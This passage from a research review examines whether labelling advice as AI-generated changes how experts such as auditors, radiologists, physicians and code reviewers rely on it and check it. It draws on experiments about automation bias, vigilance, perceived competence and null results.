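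Unlike the teachers, auditors must defend an adjustment to the client, which gives them another reason for caution. The auditors thought the bank's managers would be harder to persuade with evidence from the AI. Controlling for this belief did not change the result either, although the same reservation about single questions applies.

The AI's advice in this experiment was the stricter of the two positions, since accepting it meant reducing the bank's reported earnings. If strictness generally made a machine seem competent, auditors should have followed the AI more closely than they followed the human specialists. The case has no known correct adjustment, so the experiment measures deference rather than accuracy. Still, if auditors relied too little on the AI, a client could more easily defend a biased estimate.

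A second experiment suggests that the discount depends on how much detail auditors get about the specialist's work. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a similar case about reserves for insurance claims. The managers proposed smaller adjustments when the specialist was an AI rather than a human if they were given only a brief outline of the specialist's methods and assumptions. When the explanation was more detailed, they relied more on the AI and less on the human specialist, so the two had about equal influence.

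Commerford and Holman argue that people use the source as a shortcut when they can't examine the evidence. The Greek teachers don't fit easily into this account, because the label affected how they treated the harsh mark even though they had a complete checklist of what the student had got right and wrong.

In later work by Ulla and Commerford, summarised by Gies College of Business (2025), the description of an algorithm's adaptability influenced how much users trusted and relied on it. The perceived competence of an AI can therefore vary with how a firm describes it.

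### The capability–personalization account

Xin Qin and colleagues propose in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* that people appreciate AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment in the decision. Co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI if either condition is missing. According to MIT Sloan (2025), people readily turn to AI to forecast stock trends but may hesitate to use it to diagnose skin cancer, even if it is more accurate than a doctor.

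The auditors fit this rule reasonably well. A loan-loss estimate needs little personal treatment, but they doubted the AI's expertise, so the capability condition was probably not met. The same may be true of the Danish physicians who gave an AI prediction less weight than a dipstick test.

Neither condition seems to have held for the teachers. They rated the AI as less able than a colleague, and many thought marking should take account of a student's circumstances. About three-quarters of the comments expressing reservations about AI concerned moral or ethical blind spots, such as whether an AI would know that a student had been ill. On the capability–personalization account, these teachers should have been averse to the AI. Their ratings did show aversion, but they corrected the AI's harsh mark less than a colleague's.

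One way to reconcile these results is to read the account as a theory of which source people prefer. A teacher can prefer human markers and still be slow to change a mark that a machine has already given. The studies in the meta-analysis measured both attitudes and behaviours, and Qin and colleagues coded each outcome as one or the other.

The rule is also easier to apply after an experiment than before it. Wunderlich and colleagues found it hard to say in advance what it implied for their sports forecasts. Predicting a match relies heavily on data and needs little personalization, but people see sport as emotional and may think human experts understand it better. To use the rule to predict a result, researchers would have to ask similar experts about both conditions beforehand and specify whether the prediction was about opinions of the AI or decisions made with its advice.

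## Vigilance: how hard experts check AI-labelled advice

Vigilance is how thoroughly an expert checks advice against the evidence before accepting it. It is a behaviour, whereas expectation and perceived competence are beliefs about the source. A radiologist advised that an X-ray shows pneumonia can glance at the image and agree, or spend another minute on the area behind the heart.

Labelling advice as AI-generated could make experts check it more or less carefully. Physicians who have heard about AI mistakes may take the label as a warning, look harder and reject more wrong advice. The label may reassure those who assume that software has already examined every part of the image, so they look less. Psychologists use the term automation bias for accepting automated output with too little checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to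 research on aviation.

### What the two accounts predict

A simple model shows what a change in checking does to accuracy. Suppose that an expert thoroughly checks a share v of the suggestions and accepts the rest without looking. After a thorough check, the expert accepts right advice with probability r and rejects wrong advice with probability s. If accuracy means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, then

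accuracy with right advice: a_c = 1 − v·(1 − r)

accuracy with wrong advice: a_w = v·s

Suppose that experts who check a suggestion decide correctly 95% of the time when it is right (r = 0.95) and 70% of the time when it is wrong (s = 0.70), and that a reassuring label lowers the share of suggestions they check from 80% to 60%. Accuracy with right advice rises slightly, from 96% to 97%, because experts have fewer chances to reject good suggestions by mistake. Accuracy with wrong advice drops from 56% to 42%. A warning label that raised the share from 60% to 80% would have the opposite effects.

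The break-even advice accuracy in this model is

q* = s / (s + 1 − r)

which is 0.93 here, however much the label changes checking. Less checking therefore lowers overall accuracy unless more than 93% of the advice is right, though it also saves time that the formula doesn't count.

If labelling advice as AI-generated changed experts' view of the adviser's competence, they would accept more or less of the advice even if they checked it just as carefully. The table compares the predictions.

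| Effect of the AI label | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts check more (warning) | About the same | Higher | Longer |
| Experts check less (reassurance) | About the same | Lower | Shorter |
| The source seems more able, with the same checking | Higher | Lower | About the same |
| The source seems less able, with the same checking | Lower | Higher | About the same |

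When experts follow wrong advice, researchers can't tell from that alone whether they checked it less carefully or checked it and still deferred. The Greek teachers who corrected a harsh mark less under the AI label may have skipped the checklist of correct and incorrect parts, or they may have read it and still deferred to the mark. In their 2023 X-ray experiment, Gaube and colleagues also didn't measure how closely physicians examined the images. To find out whether a label changes vigilance, researchers need a direct measure such as reading time, use of image tools or eye movements.

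### Experiments that measured checking under different labels

The most direct test with professionals comes from software engineering, where reviewing other people's code is routine. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Each passage carried the label for some reviewers but not for others.

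Reviewers spent longer looking at code labelled as AI-generated. The label made little difference for simple passages, but it added about 5 seconds to the 15 that reviewers normally spent on a complicated six-line passage, and 15 seconds (60%) to the time they spent on a 25-line one. The researchers also measured how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points, since shorter jumps usually mean closer reading. The label didn't change this distance, although many reviewers said they had read AI-labelled code more thoroughly.

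Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took more time without being more thorough. This may understate the change, because rereading a passage in the same way is extra checking but leaves the average jump unchanged. But the label may also have added time for reasons unrelated to suspicion. It included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 reviewers used this instruction in their review, some comparing it with the code line by line. A label that named only the source might have added less time.

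The researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score whether reviewers found them, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time was useful. The interviews do suggest that a label can change what experts look for. Twelve of the 32 reviewers said they had judged labelled code by different criteria. Those with more trust in AI expected tidy logic and looked for poor style, while those with less trust concentrated on logical errors. The same label could help one reviewer find a fault and lead another to look for the wrong kind of fault.

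An earlier experiment did measure success. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java programs containing faulty code from the AI tool GitHub Copilot. They told half the participants where the code came from. Of the 14 they didn't tell, 11 hadn't realised that an AI had written it.

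The informed group fixed 57.7% of the faults and the other group 44.6% (p = 0.042). The informed group also spent more time looking at the material (254 seconds per task against 207, p = 0.050) and reported more effort. The warning account predicts this pattern. However, all the code needed repair, so the experiment doesn't show whether informed participants would also have wasted time on sound code or "corrected" it. The informed group also tended to use Copilot more for their repairs, which may have helped them fix more faults.

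Both programming experiments compared AI-labelled code with unlabelled code. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI label with a human one, but tested lay people. Two groups of 46 decided as quickly as they could whether to agree with advice about whether an X-ray showed a fracture. The advice was right in 60% to 67% of cases. The human advice supposedly came from other participants in the first experiment and from trained radiologists in the second.

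People responded more slowly to AI-labelled advice, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. The researchers then analysed the answers with the same kind of evidence-gathering model that Kloft and colleagues used in their study of a sham AI. Three things can differ in this model:

- A higher threshold means that the person wants more evidence before answering, which makes decisions slower and usually more accurate.
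- A faster rate of gathering means that the evidence seems clearer.
- A starting point closer to "agree" means that the person is inclined to accept the advice before looking at the image.

The AI label seemed to raise the threshold but leave the other two unchanged, so van Maanen and colleagues attribute the delay to caution. The first experiment supports this fairly well. In its four comparisons, the probability that the threshold was higher under the AI label ranged from 82% to 99%. The second experiment, which the researchers describe as a replication, gives weak support, with probabilities from 31% to 83%.

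The extra caution did not clearly help people reject wrong advice either. The label made no difference to agreement in the first experiment. In the second, people were slightly less likely to accept correct advice that a bone was unbroken when it came from an AI (88% against 92%). All three experiments suggest that an AI label makes people slower or more careful, but only Tang and colleagues found that the extra effort improved results.

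### Longer looking doesn't always catch the error

Physicians can pay attention to bad advice and still follow it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a screen showing an AI's recommended drug and fluid doses, some of them unsafe. The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when safe (p = 0.002).

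The physicians evidently noticed something odd about the unsafe recommendations, because their final doses of the drug that raises blood pressure were much further from those than from the safe ones. Their fluid doses, however, ended about as close to unsafe advice (155 ml per hour away) as to safe advice (171 ml per hour away). How often a physician looked at the screen didn't predict how closely they followed the advice, but with only 19 physicians, the experiment could have missed a moderate relationship.

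Other measures of attention are also hard to interpret on their own. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI support looked at less of the breast, spent longer on the suspicious areas and made more accurate decisions. Looking at less of an image can mean neglect or a better-directed search. To find out whether a label made experts more vigilant, researchers have to record accuracy as well as attention.

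### Telling radiologists different things about the same AI

Some researchers have given radiologists the same AI output but told them different things about it, to test whether a warning or a reassurance can change how they use it. These experiments don't compare an AI label with a human one.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to score 15 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Some first watched a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses or both, others watched no video, and the rest took part in a related test of explanations. The researchers had made up the AI's suggestions, one for each breast, and 8 of the 30 were wrong.

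Suggestions stayed hidden until the radiologist clicked a button, so the researchers could record when each radiologist opened them and how long each case took. The videos made no significant difference to errors or reading time. Across the experiment, radiologists scored 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

This is evidence against a strong effect of general warnings, but a moderate effect could have gone undetected because the 92 radiologists were divided into seven groups of about 13. The researchers also suggest that a general message about AI influenced the radiologists less than the images and suggestions in front of them. A warning attached to each suggestion might work differently.

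A slow reading doesn't prove that a radiologist checked the advice effectively. Radiologists who rejected a wrong suggestion and gave the right score took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds overall. But those who accepted a suggestion that exaggerated the abnormality took even longer, 113 seconds. Difficult images probably slowed everyone down and made the wrong suggestions more tempting.

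Scepticism may have contributed to some errors. When radiologists opened a correct suggestion and then gave a lower score, 96% of these mistakes came from people who hadn't watched the positive video. If the seven groups were of similar size and equally prone to this mistake, the figure would have been about 86%. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues say these radiologists may have spent a long time trying to disprove the AI. But they also report that such cases took 82 seconds, almost the same as the average, which makes this doubtful.

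A later simulation with lung scans also found little effect. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust*, radiologists received different introductory tutorials about an AI that looks for lung nodules. After seeing its output, they changed the nodules they had listed in 27 of 140 assessments and their follow-up advice in 12. The type of tutorial had no significant effect on their assessments, but with so few changes, only a large effect would have been detectable.

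Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, varied what they told radiologists about record-keeping rather than the AI's reputation. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In two later sessions they saw the same invented AI results, which were wrong on 12 of the X-rays. The researchers told them in one of these sessions that the hospital file would keep the results, and in the other that the results would be deleted.

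| Errors on the X-rays where the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the AI called normal (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Ordered an unnecessary scan when the AI called the X-ray abnormal (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Radiologists more often followed AI advice that led to unnecessary scans when they thought the AI's result would stay on file (p = 0.03). They also missed more cancers, but that difference wasn't significant (p = 0.13). Both comparisons rest on very few decisions. The analysis covers five radiologists and excludes a sixth, who had suspected the purpose of the experiment and hadn't noticed the instruction about files. Five radiologists reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions, so the difference of 5.5 percentage points in unnecessary scans is about two decisions. The difference in missed cancers is about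 one decision in 20.

The researchers suggest that radiologists hesitate to contradict an AI when a record of the disagreement could be used against them in court. If so, the instruction changed the legal risk of disagreeing and may not have affected vigilance. A radiologist could study an X-ray carefully, see nothing wrong and still order a scan because the word "Abnormal" would remain in the file. In a fourth session, the AI drew a box around each suspicious area, and radiologists missed fewer cancers (20.7%). This session always came last, so practice may have helped.

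### Automation bias in experts

Wrong suggestions often mislead even experienced physicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the readers' confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists scored 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

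*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) summarises two newer studies with similar results. In one, physicians who received error-prone answers from a language model reached 76% accuracy, compared with 90% in a control group. In the other, junior clinicians noticed only 15.8% of the false statements in medical text written by GPT-4o. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher, although people might be expected to check more carefully then.

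Researchers usually describe such results as automation bias, but accuracy figures alone don't measure how much anyone checked. A radiologist may accept a wrong score without examining the mammogram, or examine it carefully and conclude that the AI must have seen something they missed. Everyone in these experiments also knew or believed that the advice came from an AI, and a wrong suggestion from a respected colleague might have misled them just as often.

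### Physicians who didn't learn from their patients' outcomes

Experts can also check advice by comparing it with what happens afterwards. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

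The classification was meaningless, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
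|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians in both experiments treated "highly sensitive" patients more often and thought the drug worked better for them. Physicians in the second experiment also believed that a useless drug worked. The first experiment measured physicians' general attitudes to AI and their opinion of this AI's reliability, but neither significantly predicted whom they treated.

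The AI's mistake in the first experiment was harder to spot than it looks. Physicians gave the effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. The AI would therefore have seemed right to a physician who tracked only each group's recovery rate. To discover the mistake, the physician had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, and the average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

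That excuse is weaker for the useless drug. The average physician treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and treated and untreated patients recovered at the same rate. Yet physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for these patients at 47.

Vinas and colleagues didn't vary the source label, so their results don't show that physicians would have learned more from a colleague's classification. In earlier experiments, they found the same pattern among internet users without explicitly presenting the classification as the work of an AI, which suggests that any authoritative-looking classification might have this effect. The researchers also accept that a physician who knows nothing about the disease may reasonably defer to a system, though the outcomes should still have changed the ratings.

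### Error intolerance and changes during a session

Checking also affects later decisions, because an expert who catches a mistake may trust the source less afterwards. *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* cites Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people were less forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes than of a person's, even in a task where the human forecasts contained nearly twice as much error. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* adds that people are generally slow to trust such systems again after a failure.

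If experts share this intolerance, a label's effect should change during a session. In this invented example, physicians at first accept AI-labelled advice more often than human-labelled advice, but each error they notice lowers their acceptance by 10 points if the advice is labelled as AI and by 4 if it is labelled as human.

| Errors noticed so far | Advice accepted, AI label | Advice accepted, human label | Effect of the AI label |
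|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 80% | +6 points |
| 1 | 76% | 76% | none |
| 2 | 66% | 72% | −6 points |

The AI label would appear to increase deference if the wrong suggestions came near the end of the session, and to reduce it if they came near the beginning. The average effect over the whole session could be zero even though the label affected most decisions. Only errors that physicians notice would reduce their confidence, so those who check carefully would lose confidence soonest.

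The evidence that experts behave this way is thin. The difference in radiologists' ratings between the two X-ray experiments by Gaube and colleagues fits the idea but has other possible causes. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes an experiment in which the order of correct and incorrect diagnostic suggestions didn't affect whether physicians accepted later ones. More than half of the mammograms that Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists came with a wrong suggestion, yet the radiologists read slightly faster as the session went on, when growing suspicion should have slowed them down.

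These results may only mean that the physicians didn't notice the errors. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people how the forecasts had turned out, but a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never hear about it. Even with immediate outcomes, the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues mostly failed to recognise that the AI was wrong. A better test would be to tell physicians after each case whether the advice had been right, and compare how quickly their acceptance falls under an AI label and under a human one.

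### How to separate vigilance from perceived competence

The two explanations overlap, because a physician who thinks an AI is very capable may decide that its advice needs less checking. To separate them, an experiment would have to control how much physicians can check the advice and also measure how much checking they do.

Researchers could give all physicians the same 30 chest X-rays and the same advice, with ten of the suggestions wrong. Each physician would be randomly told that the advice came from an AI or from a radiologist, with the same stated track record for both. Half of each group could study the images for as long as they liked while software recorded their reading time, zooming and eye movements. The other half would see each image for exactly 20 seconds. The physicians would not learn whether the advice was right until the end, which would make it less likely that noticing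 errors changed the label's effect.

If the label works only by changing how long physicians look, it should affect how often they accept wrong advice when they choose their own viewing time, but not when that time is fixed. If it works only by changing how competent the source seems, the effect should be about the same in both conditions. Physicians can still concentrate more or less during a fixed 20 seconds, so researchers would need to record eye movements in both conditions.

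Adding two groups of physicians could show whether perceived competence itself changes how carefully physicians check the advice. Both groups would read the AI label, but one would learn that the system is right 80% of the time and the other that it is right 95% of the time. If the second group spent less time looking at the X-rays, perceived competence would affect decisions partly through vigilance.

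The main comparison would need a large sample. Suppose the label changes acceptance of wrong advice by 12 percentage points with free viewing and not at all with fixed viewing. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 540 decisions on wrong advice in each of the four groups. If each physician made ten such decisions, the study would need at least 220 physicians, and more in practice because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Gaube and colleagues recruited 223 for their 2023 experiment, so such a study is feasible.

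## When the label makes no difference, and how experts differ from lay people

In some experiments, people treated AI-labelled and human-labelled advice alike. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, for instance, the label had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers wrote in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* that physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice "regardless of its source". That claim is stronger than the result supports, because the experiment may have missed an effect of the label.

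### Null results with physicians

A news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, physicians who also teach. They rated consultation advice from an AI as highly as advice from a human specialist, and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed had given them. These physicians were probably non-task experts, since physicians usually consult specialists about problems outside their own field. The internal and emergency physicians in the 2021 X-ray experiment were also non-task experts, and their ratings showed no significant difference either.

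Equal adoption doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, because a label can change which advice physicians adopt without changing how much they adopt. Suppose 80% of the advice is right, and physicians adopt 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice under a human label, but 82% and 42% under an AI label. They adopt 74% of all recommendations either way. But they respond correctly, by adopting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, in 74% of cases under the human label and 77% under the AI label.

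A null result rules out only effects outside its confidence interval. If two groups of 50 physicians made one decision each and 70% of both groups adopted the advice, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend 18 percentage points on either side of zero.

Vodrahalli and colleagues also found no difference in their experiment with 37 dermatologists, who decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The image model that produced the advice was correct for 83.3% of the lesions.

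| | AI label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| Answers changed after advice | 29.7% | 29.8% |

The averages are very close, but the estimate of the label's effect is imprecise. In the researchers' statistical model, the AI label multiplied the odds of changing an answer by about 1.15. If the published margin of error is a 95% interval, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.63 to 2.1. A dermatologist who changes 30% of answers under the human label would then change between 21% and 47% under the AI label. Judging by its size, the margin is probably a standard error, which would make the range wider.

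The dermatologists would have scored 83% by copying the model, but they scored about 9 points lower under both labels. In this experiment, general reluctance to follow the advice lowered accuracy far more than the choice of label, which made a difference of 0.2 points.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* had physicians rate answers to their own clinical questions from 1 to 5, first knowing that a language model had helped to produce them and later without knowing whether a model or a person had written them. Median ratings were about the same in both stages. However, the second stage included answers written by people, so the content changed along with what the physicians knew about its source, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. The ratings also measured satisfaction rather than decisions.

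### Whether to use advice, and how far to move

Vodrahalli and colleagues' much larger experiments with lay people help explain what a label can change. Each of the 436 participants did one of four tasks, which were assigning paintings to art periods, identifying cities from photographs, spotting sarcasm in Reddit posts, and guessing from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year.

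| Task | Source that participants thought would do better | Answers changed, human label | Answers changed, AI label | Accuracy gain, human label | Accuracy gain, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% | 7.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Cities | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% | 3.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Sarcasm | People | 39.8% | 34.0% | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |

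The AI label made people about 6 points more likely to use the advice on three tasks and about 6 points less likely on the fourth. In each case they relied more on the source they thought was better at the task.

The researchers summarise this in what they call the activation–integration model. A person first decides whether to use the advice (activation), and then how far to move towards it (integration). In its simplest form,

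average movement = share of answers in which people use the advice × average movement when they use it

If people who use advice move halfway towards it on average, the figures for paintings give an average movement, across all participants, of 0.23 of the distance under the human label and 0.26 under the AI label. The label changes the share of people who use the advice but not how far those people move.

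The evidence for the second half of that claim is reasonable but not conclusive. Among people who switched to the other answer after receiving advice, Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference between the labels on any task. But they counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.01, which makes a real difference easier to miss. A separate model of how far people moved their answers also found no clear effect of the label. Experiments with about 200 people in the UK and 200 in Asia gave similar results.

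People whose belief in their assigned source was one standard deviation stronger had about 28% higher odds of using its advice. The label's own estimated effect was smaller and much less certain, so most of the label's influence may come from what people think an AI can do.

The evidence for this explanation was weaker when the researchers changed the stated accuracy of the advice on the painting task. The link between belief and use was positive when participants read that the advice was 80% accurate, but it disappeared at 65% and turned negative at 95%. Participants also gave their opinion of the source after finishing the task, so the experience could have shaped their opinions. This is less likely because a small group asked both before and after showed no systematic change.

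In the sarcasm task, the label changed participants' behaviour but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute this to the advice being wrong on more of the sarcasm items, but by their own figures it was right more often for sarcasm (78.9%) than for paintings (76.6%) or incomes (73.4%). Another possible reason, based on the break-even formula, is that the advice was only about 6 points more accurate than participants on their own, so following it slightly more or less often would hardly change their overall score.

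In July 2026, Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the data from these four tasks. For advice of different strengths, they plotted people's beliefs after the advice against their beliefs before it, and found similar curves under both labels. They describe this as suggestive evidence that changing only the label may not affect how people update their beliefs.

The two analyses are compatible. A change of 6 points in how often people use advice makes only a small difference to average beliefs, because many people don't change their beliefs under either label. Averaging across tasks shrinks the difference further, because the effect in the sarcasm task is in the opposite direction. The simple average of the four effects on use is about 3 points, half the size of the effect in any single task.

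### What a null result can mean

The dermatologist experiment shows how easily a small study can miss an effect. If the standard deviation of dermatologists' final accuracy were 10 points, which is a plausible guess, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between labels would extend about 6.5 points either way. Narrowing it to 2 points either way would require about 380 dermatologists, or fewer if researchers adjusted for each person's accuracy before the advice. Researchers who want to show that a label doesn't matter should first state the smallest effect that would matter in practice, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit.

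High accuracy can also leave little room for improvement. A label that multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.5 raises accuracy from 70% to 78%, but only from 97% to 98%. Similarly, participants in the lay experiments who were already almost certain of an answer couldn't move the slider far enough towards advice that agreed with them to count as having used it.

Participants may also not notice the label, or not believe it. If one person in five misses the label, for example, an effect of 6 points shrinks to 4.8. Disbelief may be more common among experts, who know how their colleagues reason and which mistakes they tend to make. The dermatologists who were told the advice came from a human saw the output of an image model. Vodrahalli and colleagues add that real human advice usually comes from a known and trusted colleague, and an unnamed adviser can't stand in for one.

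Kovach and colleagues raise a related objection to the identical-advice design. A human adviser chosen because their advice looks like an AI's isn't a typical human adviser. In their own experiment, people's unaided judgements about whether someone in a photograph was over 21 matched the AI's in only 62.5% of cases. So even when a study finds no effect of labels, replacing a colleague with an AI could still change decisions.

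Finally, people may react strongly to the label but in opposite directions. In an invented example, 100 physicians receive the same advice, and the AI label changes the behaviour of 80 of them.

| Group | Advice accepted, human label | Advice accepted, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| 40 physicians who trust an AI more than a colleague | 80% | 90% |
| 40 physicians who trust an AI less than a colleague | 80% | 70% |
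| 20 physicians who ignore the label | 80% | 80% |
| All 100 physicians | 80% | 80% |

The label's effect would appear in the spread of individual results, so a researcher who compared only the averages would miss it. If each physician judged 20 cases, the standard deviation of their acceptance rates would be about 9 points under the human label, from chance alone, and about 12.5 points under the AI label. Researchers could also ask about attitudes to AI before the experiment and compare the label's effect between enthusiasts and sceptics.

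Individual reactions to AI vary. About a third of the Danish physicians hardly responded to the AI tool, while others responded strongly. But reactions to the label would cancel out fully only if enough experts followed AI-labelled advice more than human-labelled advice to balance the sceptics. None of the null results with physicians shows that this happened.

Effects on accuracy can cancel out even when everyone reacts to the label in the same way. Suppose an AI label raises the share of advice that physicians adopt after initially disagreeing with it by 10 percentage points, and the advice is right 75% of the time. In the simple model where the break-even equals the physician's own accuracy, a physician who is right 60% of the time gains 1.5 percentage points, and one who is right 90% of the time loses 1.5. A study with equal numbers of these two groups would find no effect on average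 accuracy.

### Expertise among clinicians

The participants' expertise could therefore decide whether a label helps. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 participants each. Expertise was the factor these studies examined most often. The original researchers usually defined it by experience or level of training, so "nonexpert" here generally means a more junior or less specialised clinician.

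| What the studies measured | Number of studies | How experts compared with nonexperts |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in performance with AI help | 17 | Similar in 9, smaller in 6, larger in 2 |
| Attitudes to the AI | 5 | Less favourable in 4, no relationship in 1 |
| Agreement with the AI's advice | 10 | Lower in 5, no clear relationship in 5 |

Jackson and colleagues give the total for performance as 16 in their discussion, but their counts add up to 17.

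The nine studies that found similar improvement in experts and nonexperts are weaker evidence of equality than their number suggests. Detecting a difference between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many participants as detecting an effect of the same size in the whole sample, so small studies will often fail to detect a real difference between experts and nonexperts. Counting studies also gives a study of 30 clinicians the same weight as a study of several hundred.

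Jackson and colleagues suggest that expertise mainly affects how readily clinicians accept advice. Experts tend to trust the AI less, and in two of the reviewed studies, including the 2021 X-ray experiment, they followed less of the wrong advice. Since experts also have the least to gain from the advice, the researchers consider their lower trust broadly appropriate as a group, though individual clinicians often fail to tell right advice from wrong.

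The review contains less evidence on labels, because most of the studies concern AI help in general. Jackson and colleagues cite only three that compared how often people accepted AI advice and human advice. In two of them, clinicians accepted advice more often when they believed it came from a person. Only 2 of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used a simulated AI.

### Dermatologists and lay participants

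Vodrahalli and colleagues used similar procedures with dermatologists and lay people, which allows a rough comparison. The painting task is the closest match, since lay people started at about 66% accuracy and dermatologists at about 68%. The AI label made lay people 6.4 percentage points more likely to change an answer but had no visible effect on the dermatologists.

The dermatologists were also less willing to use advice of any kind. They changed about 30% of their answers, compared with roughly half on the painting task. The odds of using the advice were less than half as high for dermatologists with an additional 8.6 years in practice, which was one standard deviation in this group.

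A label can change fewer answers when people seldom use advice. On the painting task, the AI label raised the use of advice by about a seventh. The same proportional increase would raise the dermatologists' use of advice from 30% to 34%, which an experiment with 37 people would be very unlikely to detect. The comparison therefore doesn't show that labels have no effect on experts. The dermatologists also differed from the lay participants in other ways. For example, they worked unpaid, while the lay participants earned bonuses for good answers.

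The experiment also does not confirm that experts' beliefs about AI work the same way as lay people's. The published coefficient is +0.244 for lay people and −0.283 for dermatologists, although Vodrahalli and colleagues write that the sign for dermatologists was consistent with their earlier results. The dermatologists' figure is so uncertain that it is compatible with a positive link, a negative one or none.

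### Why credibility ratings are weak evidence about experts

Many of the lay studies measure opinions of advice rather than decisions. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two such experiments with 2,280 people in total. The label attributed the advice to an AI, a human physician, or both together. Participants rated AI-labelled advice lower and were less willing to follow it. Adding a physician to the label didn't remove the penalty.

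These results are some evidence of how patients may receive advice, but much weaker evidence of how a physician will use it. A patient reading advice online usually has little besides its source to judge its quality by, whereas a radiologist can look at the X-ray.

Even among lay people, the label seems to affect how credible they find advice more than whether they think it should be taken. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, about 1,500 people read health advice attributed to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. They rated its credibility and judged whether the person in the scenario should take it. The source accounted for about 3% of the variation in credibility ratings, after allowing for the other factors, but only 1% of the variation in judgements about taking the advice. Both answers concerned someone else's choice, and neither had consequences for the participant.

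A label can also affect true and false information differently. For *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), Teng Lin and Yiqing Zhang showed 433 people recruited online in China true and false science posts, with or without an AI label. Credibility was rated from 1 to 5. The label lowered the credibility of true posts and raised that of false ones. Among people with negative views of AI, it lowered the credibility of true posts even more, and still raised that of false posts, but by less.

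If readers acted on these ratings, they would accept less of the true information and more of the false. A change in the decision criterion alone can't produce this pattern. The label would have made readers worse at telling true information from false, which is more worrying than ordinary algorithm aversion.

There are good reasons not to expect the same reversal among experts. The participants judged short social media posts, not problems they had trained to solve, and the study compared the AI label with no label rather than with a human label. Experts can often check advice against independent evidence, which should limit how much a label makes an error seem true.

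### When the label and the writing style disagree

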